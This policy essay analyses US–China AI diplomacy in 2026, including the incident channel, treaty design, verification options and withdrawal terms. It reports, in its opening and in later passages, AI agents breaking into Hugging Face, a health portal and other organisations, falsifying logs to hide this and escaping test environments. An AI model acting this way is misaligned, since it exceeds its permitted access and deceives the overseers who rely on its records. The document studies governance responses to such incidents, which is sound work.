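In mid-July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. According to VOA, Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

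These incidents could have led to an agreement through shared alarm more directly than any earlier event, because the developers had lost control of their own systems. A government that reads about agents escaping from an American company has some reason to worry about its own laboratories. But all the systems were American, so the attack also showed Beijing how capable American agents had become.

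Some of the industry reacted before governments did. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators to work within AI companies, coordination among companies on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to slow down, and on 23 September the two men briefed the UN Security Council. Unlike the declarations of 2023, the council can create binding obligations. But the United States and China both have a veto, so it can't act on AI until both have agreed.

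Trump did not accept the argument for slowing down. He told reporters on 26 September that the "United States of America is not going to be putting on brakes," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Three days later he and executives of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It involves only the US government and American companies, so it gives China no assurance. It could help a treaty if the auditors one day supply evidence that another government could use, but it might also hinder one by letting American officials think they have dealt with the problem.

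### What the two governments agreed in September

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The American list is the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), whose contents appear in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese list is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

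| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

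The sentences match so closely that officials must have settled the wording together, but they appear in two separate lists rather than one signed document. The American list includes an agreement between the leaders to use the term "super intelligence". Mint reports that China's foreign ministry told reporters only that it "respects the US side's wording". The ministry continued to write "artificial intelligence". Since the two sides describe their agreement on this term differently, they might also disagree about whether an escaped agent counts as an incident.

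Neither text defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one, or imposes any limits. The Chinese list adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". That memorandum isn't about AI, but it could be just as useful if an AI system causes a military scare.

The dialogue would probably have happened without the July attack. Bessent had promised the protocol on rogue actors in May, and officials had already held a first round of AI talks before Xi arrived. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described that round as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange because this first round had already taken place.

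The incident channel is more likely to have resulted from the July attack. It deals with what went wrong then, and Berkowitz reports that Bessent concentrated on it in his meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. At those talks the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Ten weeks from attack to agreement is quick, even compared with the eight months between the Cuban missile crisis and the hotline. But the governments agreed only to establish a channel. Apparently neither had refused one before July, whereas Khrushchev had refused a partial test ban before the missile crisis, so the attack may only have raised the priority of an idea that was already easy to agree on.

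### Getting the channel to work

A telephone line is simple to set up, but Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff.

The United States already has part of this, but only at the state level. GCSP describes a California law that requires companies to report critical safety incidents, including the theft of model weights and loss of control, and a New York law with a reporting window of about 72 hours. Chinese frameworks also call for rapid reporting, according to GCSP. But a report to an office in California doesn't automatically reach whoever has to warn Beijing, and a warning 72 hours after an agent escapes might be too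 late.

The threshold is harder, and the experts VOA interviewed would set it differently. Triolo thinks the likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack, which prompted the channel, would clearly have met Triolo's threshold but quite possibly not Chan's, so the channel might not have covered it.

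Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The distinction is sensible, but officials may not be able to apply it in time. RAND's exercise showed how long a government can spend trying to work out which it faces. A warning from the other government would be most useful during that time, if the recipient believed it.

A bilateral channel also leaves out everyone else. Australia would have learned nothing from it about its health portal.

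### November in Shenzhen

Both September texts promised another exchange around November, when the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) were due to meet in the Chinese city of Shenzhen. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest description so far of the dialogue's purpose. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as saying, "We also expect to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models". Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he also told his audience to have no illusions about the two countries' differences. Nearly seven weeks after the summit, he still described the incident channel as something the two countries were establishing.

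On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The presidents still met three days later, for about an hour.

In the official Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control". He had used nearly the same phrase in Washington, according to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). Xinhua mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel, so its account doesn't show whether officials held the promised exchange as a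 separate session or, if they did, what they achieved.

It also omits the understanding on military AI, which Bessent called one of the trip's major achievements. On 20 November he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he said this meant that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports both versions, which are quite different promises. The first would require human involvement even when a drone chooses a single target, while the second would let the drone choose for itself as long as a person had ordered the operation.

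There is no agreed text, so nobody can say which promise the presidents made. The 2024 nuclear understanding was narrower, but it concerned a single, clearly identifiable decision.

Bessent's other remarks suggest that the shared alarm is limited. He called American companies' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. If each government mostly fears the other's AI, more fear will not necessarily bring them closer together.

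Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. The summit is an unpromising place for a wider agreement because the United States, which is hosting, has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

### First steps, or close to the ceiling

One can read this record hopefully. GCSP argued in early July, before the attack, that governments with very different politics were worried about the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion, and systems that their operators can't control. Their rules had also started to look alike. South Korean, Chinese and draft American rules all single out models that took roughly 10²⁶ computing operations or more to train, and several countries want tests before release. GCSP also pointed out that cooperation on civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance started with narrow, practical measures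 and expanded.

On this reading, the September agreement is the first such measure for AI. VOA's experts also had modest hopes. Sisson thought even a small agreement in November could lay a foundation for later ones. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought the realistic aim was only to start discussing how each country sees the risks. Early steps in older cases were just as modest. The 1963 hotline imposed no limits, but a test ban followed within two months.

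Similar national rules are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, though. Two governments can adopt the same threshold because they read the same research, and still refuse to let each other check who has crossed it. The opinion piece also promoted a report that proposes a global compact on these four risks, so it was likely to emphasise agreement.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, is less hopeful. He thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most that the current relationship allows. According to VOA's summary of his argument, the United States leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and this competition complicates any talks on cooperation. He isn't against the dialogue, which he thinks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

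Trump's remarks after the summit support McGuire. According to CBS News, he told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," and put the American lead at one to two years. In Ikenberry's theory, such a lead is a reason to negotiate only if the leader expects to lose it, and Trump said the United States would keep it. If Xi expects China to close the gap, both sides are confident about the race, and the earlier bargaining models suggest that this leaves much less room for a deal.

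The two governments also want the talks to lead to different outcomes. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a spokesman for China's foreign ministry said two days after the summit lists came out that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. Anyone who hopes the talks will lead to further steps has to explain how, given that one of the governments has already ruled out the next one.

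Chesterman offers a way to reconcile the two readings by arguing that major changes to global institutions require a crisis, such as the world wars or Hiroshima. His examples suffer from case-selection bias, since all of them are crises that did produce institutions. Still, the Hugging Face attack was tiny by comparison, and a ceiling that held in 2026 might not hold after something much worse. McGuire's claim leaves this possibility open because it is about the relationship as it stands.

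For now, McGuire's reading fits the evidence better. Everything the two governments have agreed to since July required little of either, and the one measure that affected computing power made it harder for China to access. The last dialogue of this kind lapsed after a single session.

### What would separate the two readings

More friendly meetings would be very weak evidence, because they are likely under both readings. Suppose someone considers the two readings equally likely. The chance that the two governments publish a threshold for the incident channel within a year might be 60% if this is a real opening and 20% if they are near the ceiling. Publication would then raise the probability of an opening from 50% to 75%, and no publication within the year would lower it to about 33%. Another statement about human control might have a 90% chance under the first reading and 70% under the second,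 so it would raise the probability only to about 56%. These percentages are guesses, and the governments could also agree on a threshold in private, but the difference between strong and weak evidence doesn't depend much on the exact numbers.

The trade truce provides an early test of whether both governments value the AI talks for their own sake, because the talks began inside the trade consultations. The truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If it collapsed and officials kept meeting about AI, that would suggest that both governments do value the talks themselves. The meeting in Shenzhen so soon after the new chip rules slightly supports this view, though the presidents had many other reasons to meet.

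A US federal law requiring companies to report incidents would be stronger evidence, because Triolo's channel can't work properly without a reporting system and companies would notice the cost. Any step that required a small sacrifice would also be stronger evidence, such as American evaluators showing their Chinese counterparts how they test models for dangerous cyber skills, or Beijing letting foreigners examine a Chinese model. If McGuire is right, such steps won't happen while the relationship stays as it is.

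Another incident of about the same size would be the best test of the channel agreed in September. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network and Washington used the channel to warn Beijing within hours, the agreement would have had a practical effect that no declaration since 2022 has had. If Beijing learned about the break-in from the news, much as the Soviet Union's neighbours learned about Chernobyl after a Swedish power plant detected the radiation, that would cast doubt on whether the agreement had changed anything.

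## What states could sign in time, and whether it would last

After an AI shock, negotiators would have to choose among agreements they could finish in months. Proposing one means predicting that governments would accept it while still frightened and keep to it afterwards. Such predictions should be modest. Campaigners had two years to use the attention that ChatGPT brought them, and Leicht (2024) concluded in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that the window was too small for what they attempted.

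### Legal shortcuts

A framework treaty lets governments agree on general aims first and leave the demanding rules to later protocols. Governments took this approach to protecting the ozone layer, and agreed on limits within about two and a half years of the framework. The climate agreements are a less encouraging precedent. Governments adopted a framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol, with emission limits for richer countries, in 1997. The protocol took effect in 2005, without the United States.

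In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) thinks AI moves too fast for the usual order of signing a framework first and agreeing on limits later. He considers a cap on the computing power used to train a model, signed by China and the NATO countries. The cap would apply from the start, and the parties would decide later what would justify raising it. This would protect people sooner, but it would lose most of the time a framework saves, because governments would have to accept the cap, the hardest part, first.

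Provisional application means that governments follow a treaty before it formally takes effect for them. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the United States threatened to bomb Syria. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September and agreed to apply it provisionally until it took effect a month later. Inspectors arrived on 1 October, less than six weeks after the attack. The treaty and its inspectorate had existed for years, so nobody had to create them first. Other countries then destroyed most of the 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Syria declared. But Syria had not declared everything, and UN-backed investigators blamed it for another sarin attack in 2017.

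A government can usually end provisional application just by announcing that it won't join the treaty, as Russia did with the Energy Charter Treaty in 2009. Until then, the obligations are binding. Arbitrators later ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to shareholders of the oil company Yukos under that treaty, even though Russia had never ratified it.

American presidents can also avoid the two-thirds vote in the Senate by seeking ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress. That was all the Soviet-American Interim Agreement of 1972 needed to freeze the number of missile launchers for five years. A president acting alone can move faster, but American law requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any agreement that limits the country's armaments in a militarily significant way. It is unclear whether a private company's AI model would count as an armament. Even if it didn't, the president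 would need some power under domestic law to stop the company from training it.

Agreements made without a Senate vote are easy to leave. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement this way, left it, rejoined and then gave notice that it would leave again. But Senate approval gives a treaty only limited protection. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, and President George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002 without asking senators.

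Governments can also accept obligations now that apply only after a defined event. A group of oil-importing countries did this in November 1974, a year after the Arab oil embargo. If the group's supplies fell by 7%, members would have to cut consumption and share their oil. In 1979 the Iranian revolution disrupted exports and the price of oil more than doubled, but the sharing scheme didn't start because it was designed for shortages rather than price rises, and the group's shortfall stayed below 7%.

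An AI treaty with a trigger could go wrong in the same way. If it applied only after an AI system had caused a certain number of deaths, the Hugging Face attack would not have triggered it. The country that stood to lose from the rules would also have a reason to deny that the event had happened, and a company might hold the only evidence. But governments could sign such a treaty before they knew whose system would fail, which is about as close as a safety agreement can get to Young's veil of uncertainty.

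The fastest way to bind states after a shock is an order from the UN Security Council, which no state has to sign. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Council ordered every country to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets. Much of the text came from a 1999 convention that only four countries had ratified by the time of the attacks. The international obligations that followed Chernobyl took far longer.

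The resolution has no expiry date and does not define terrorism, and human rights groups have accused governments of using it to justify repression. It also restrained terrorists far more than the council's permanent members. An AI version might require every country to keep dangerous model weights away from terrorists, but the United States and China could each veto a resolution that limited their own laboratories.

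### Writing the text before the crisis

Chatham House wants governments to have treaties ready "off the shelf". States would agree beforehand on the main obligations, the technical language and a general approach to compliance. The rest would come in modules that negotiators could choose from to suit the crisis. Existing bodies would do the monitoring where possible. Agreed red lines would mark unacceptable risks, and crossing one, for example by using AI to design a biological weapon, would trigger a prepared procedure for reporting the threat.

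Some measures need no treaty. The Financial Stability Board could extend its existing crisis arrangements to a market crash caused by AI, and a UN office could write procedures for cross-border incidents.

The plan saves time partly by leaving enforcement, costs and limits on sovereignty until the treaty is about to take effect. AI agreements are most likely to fail on these questions, and the Pandemic Agreement shows what can happen when governments adopt a text and postpone the hardest annex. The same chapter also describes globally agreed, binding action to stop autonomous systems from escalating a crisis as "decades away at best", which seems inconsistent with the hope in the paper for rapid, binding change after a crisis.

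Leicht's approach is less demanding. If each shock leads to a narrow deal on whatever has just gone wrong, diplomats should arrive with a few small measures that already work. One candidate is GCSP's suggested definition of a critical incident, which covers stolen model weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks, failed biological safeguards, deception that gets past safety measures, behaviour outside intended limits and serious loss of control. Another is a "no-blame hotline" for suspected AI incidents, which Kwan Yee Ng of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI suggested in Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*. Small measures can fail too. American officials complain that China often hasn't answered the existing military hotline.

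The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* ranks incident notification as the most feasible subject for the two governments to agree on, and lists shared methods of testing models as another. Such methods might later help them agree on a threshold for dangerous cyber skills, so a narrow measure can make a broader one easier to reach.

One objection to both approaches is that a text written early will fit the wrong crisis, as the oil-sharing scheme did. The summer of 2026 provides a small test. GCSP's definition of an incident appeared shortly before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and it described that kind of event well. Washington and Beijing still didn't define an incident in the texts they published in September, either because they didn't want a definition or because they couldn't agree on one.

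More ambitious drafts also exist. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want the United States and China to lead a group of countries that would limit the size of training runs and curb dangerous research. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, includes a preamble and articles. Diplomats therefore have wording to work from. But the guidelines that became the Chernobyl conventions were useful because experts from about 30 countries had already argued over them. With a campaigner's draft, governments would have to start that argument during the crisis.

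Red lines are also hard to define precisely enough to enforce. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026, a deadline they are not on course to meet. In December 2025, experts at a meeting in Athens were still exploring how to make such lines measurable and enforceable, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026). A red line such as "no loss of control" is easy to support but hard to apply to specific cases, such as an agent that left its test environment for an hour.

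How to divide effort between the two approaches depends on how much a broad treaty would achieve. Suppose a narrow measure that fits the crisis has a 20% chance of adoption and a broad treaty has 2%. The broad treaty is the better use of a negotiator's time only if it would reduce the danger by more than ten times as much. Someone who expects superintelligence soon might well believe that. But pushing for the broad treaty could also spoil the narrow talks. McGuire wants the US-China dialogue to aim for agreements that place some constraints on both countries. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this treats a conversation about reducing risks as an arms control negotiation.

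The two approaches could overlap, since a module is more or less a narrow measure. The case for starting with narrow measures is stronger, because governments can test something like a hotline before a crisis, which they can't do with a dormant treaty.

### What inspectors could check

Governments that don't trust each other, such as those of the United States and China, can promise only what the other side can check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys the options for verification and finds that most would need years of research and development. But it also argues that access can often substitute for technology, because an inspector inside a data centre doesn't need a chip that reports its location.

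| Measure | Could governments use it soon? | What it would help to check |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Many kinds of promise, if insiders talk |
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Yes, with access to data centres | That declared chips stay where they are |
| Inspectors inside AI companies | Yes, with far more access | Limits on research and training |
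| Slow connections between groups of chips | Probably, with small changes to existing technology | That chips serve customers and don't train large models |
| Tamper-proof processors attached to chips | One version might take under two years to develop | What the chips are computing, without revealing secrets |
| Repeating a sample of the declared work | Only in a data centre that both sides trust | The size of training runs |
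| Tests of a rival's models | Basic versions, but the science is immature | Dangerous abilities |

Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside world. The chips could still answer customers' questions, which requires sending out little more than text. But they would be of little use in a large training run, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange huge amounts of data.

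These estimates date from November 2024, and it would be wrong to assume that researchers have since finished the work. In September 2026 Singer still called the science of verification "nascent", in Leicht and Singer (2026), *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*

Counting chips would be enough to verify a treaty only if inspectors found nearly all of them. A good chip from 2023 could perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. At that rate, a hidden site with 5,000 chips would need about 19 months for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in several national rules. Twenty such sites working together would need about a month. Scher and Thiergart warn that spreading training over many places would make cheating easier, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search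 for secret buildings, because so few companies can make advanced chips.

AI Frontiers argues that human inspectors could do nearly everything a slowdown requires. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, where they would question employees and have read-only access to code, messages and experiment records. Most of these companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, so much of the monitoring system exists. Inspectors could then enforce a ban on AI systems that design their successors without human direction.

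Inspecting whole laboratories would expose almost every trade secret a company has. AI Frontiers replies that states can steal most of those secrets anyway, and that American and Russian inspectors counted each other's warheads for more than two decades. The comparison is flawed because inspectors might learn how to build better AI by reading a laboratory's code, but they don't learn how to build better warheads by counting them. Even a government that suspects theft may refuse to hand over the rest of its secrets. Inspection of whole laboratories therefore seems technically ready, but it would take a very frightening shock to make it politically acceptable.

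The promises governments could make after a shock depend largely on how compliance could be checked. They could promise within weeks to report incidents, since a country harmed by an unreported incident would sometimes find out for itself. If inspectors had access to data centres, governments could also declare their chips and have them counted. A limit on training would need either intrusive inspections or technology that isn't ready.

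Limits on risk itself are further off. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says that ideally, independent assessors would hold companies below a maximum level of risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month, but that this needs more preparation. A 1% monthly risk adds up to about 11% a year, and nobody can yet measure such a risk well enough to tell 1% from 3%.

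### Terms for ending, changing and leaving a deal

A government that can't tell how a treaty will affect it may still agree to join for a limited term. Barbara Koremenos made this argument in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), using the Non-Proliferation Treaty as her main case. The superpowers wanted the treaty to last indefinitely, but Italy and West Germany did not want to give up nuclear weapons forever without knowing how that would affect them. The compromise was a term of 25 years, with a review every five. In 1995, when members knew how the treaty worked, they made it permanent.

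In her model, governments weigh the losses from renegotiating against the losses from keeping terms that no longer fit. Suppose each renegotiation causes a loss of 25 units, and the yearly loss from outdated terms starts at zero and rises by 2 units a year. A five-year term is then best, with an average total loss of 10 units a year, compared with 14.5 for a two-year term and 12.5 for a ten-year one. If the terms went out of date four times as fast, the best length would fall to two and a half years. The speed of change in AI favours short terms, but slow and painful negotiations between Washington and Beijing favour long ones.

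Finke recommends that his cap on computing power last five years. In that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the deal by two years or end it. Finke surveyed eight earlier arrangements, from the 1922 naval treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none that defined success and ended once the parties achieved it. Their exit terms mostly covered members who wanted to leave early.

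Finke says less about tightening the cap than about relaxing it, though tightening may matter as much. He acknowledges that AI would keep improving under a cap because developers would find better methods and data. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given result every year, a training run at the limit would achieve after five years what had once taken 32 times as much computing power. The cap would become much weaker even if no one voted to relax it. The Montreal Protocol's procedure for tightening its limits would be a better model for this problem than an expiry date.

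An expiry date also helps whichever side has pulled ahead by then. Suppose two sides equally split a deal worth 100 units. Five years later, one side could expect 60 without a deal and the other only 10. If the deal expires, they have to bargain again, and an equal split of the 30-unit surplus gives the leader 75 and its rival 25. If the deal continues until both agree to end it, the leader can get its 60 only by breaking the deal, which isn't worthwhile if it would lose more than 10 through sanctions and damaged trust.

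Automatic continuation therefore protects the side that falls behind. But neither government knows when it signs which side that will be, and each may fear being stuck in a treaty more than losing its protection. An expiry date makes the deal easier to sign because it gives each side a way out, but it also lets either side end the deal by declining to renew it.

It may not even make the deal attractive to Beijing. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* argues that a slowdown now would freeze the American lead just as China's advantages, such as faster growth in electricity supply, are starting to matter. A short cap would disadvantage China less than a long one, but would also be less valuable to Washington.

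Withdrawal clauses raise the same difficulty. Several arms treaties let a member leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and each member decides for itself whether they have. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, changed its mind before the notice period ended, and left in 2003. Many governments don't accept that it left lawfully, but it still tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

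Finke would allow states to withdraw from an AI treaty with four months' notice, because that is about the fastest anyone has built a very large data centre. If a country outside the treaty started to catch up, the members would have time to respond. About seven in ten of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and a co-author studied required longer notice. The four-month period does less to protect members from each other. A member that leads in AI could fill its data centres with permitted work, give notice, and switch the same chips to training on the day its withdrawal took effect.

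He would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up, partly because the naval treaty, which bound its members for more than 13 years before any could leave, did fairly well. Dropping the clause would make the commitment firmer but probably make the treaty harder to sign. For an agreement made in a hurry, a longer notice period seems a better compromise than no right to withdraw, especially if inspections continue until the notice period ends.

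### Whether to wait for a warning shot

Preparing for a shock could encourage people to wait for a disaster that persuades everyone, and a useful warning may never come. AI improves in small steps, so people can get used to incidents that would have shocked them two years earlier. The companies most likely to notice a serious failure also have the most to lose by reporting it. A system capable of causing a catastrophe might not fail in a small way first.

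People can also interpret the same warning differently. The Indian Express says the escapes of AI agents in 2026 resulted from poorly designed testing environments. Someone who believes that will want better ones rather than a treaty. When Amodei called for slower development in September, China's foreign ministry dismissed the call as fearmongering, which Singer thinks was partly out of fear of American containment.

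Singer also thinks Beijing's position could change if Chinese companies began to see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. This is plausible, since *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang 2026) describes Chinese technology and policy circles as sceptical of a slowdown rather than opposed to it, much like their American counterparts. If Singer is right, a failure in a Chinese laboratory might do more for an agreement than another failure in an American one, though nobody can plan for that.

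Even a warning that everyone believes can make things worse. The first Soviet nuclear test led the United States to build a more powerful bomb, and an AI system that broke into military networks could have the same effect. Hospitals and banks might also depend on the failed model by then, so governments would look for a quick repair instead of switching it off.

If governments did act, they might act badly. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves warn that a crisis without preparation could produce rules that are "badly designed and prone to failure". The terrorism resolution of 2001 shows how long an omission made in haste can last. An AI treaty written in three weeks might set a computing-power threshold that better methods made useless within a few years, and leave governments feeling that they had dealt with the problem.

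The usual reply is that one can prepare for a shock without relying on it. Scher and Thiergart note that many ways of checking compliance with an international agreement would also help a government enforce its own laws, so the work would be useful even if no treaty followed. A tested hotline would be just as useful if the next opportunity came from an election. CFG's *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe* applies the same idea in choosing twenty policies that do well in all five of its AI scenarios.

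This reply is right about most of the measures above, but people who agree to prepare what is "useful whatever happens" may disagree about what is useful. One of CFG's aims is to build Europe's capacity to compete, which could help Europe in every scenario but also add another competitor to the AI race. The reply also fits some preparations better than others. A law requiring companies to report serious incidents and inspectors who can audit a data centre would be worth having even if no shock ever came. A complete treaty on superintelligence that no government has agreed to negotiate depends on a particular kind of crisis, so it should get a smaller share of the effort.
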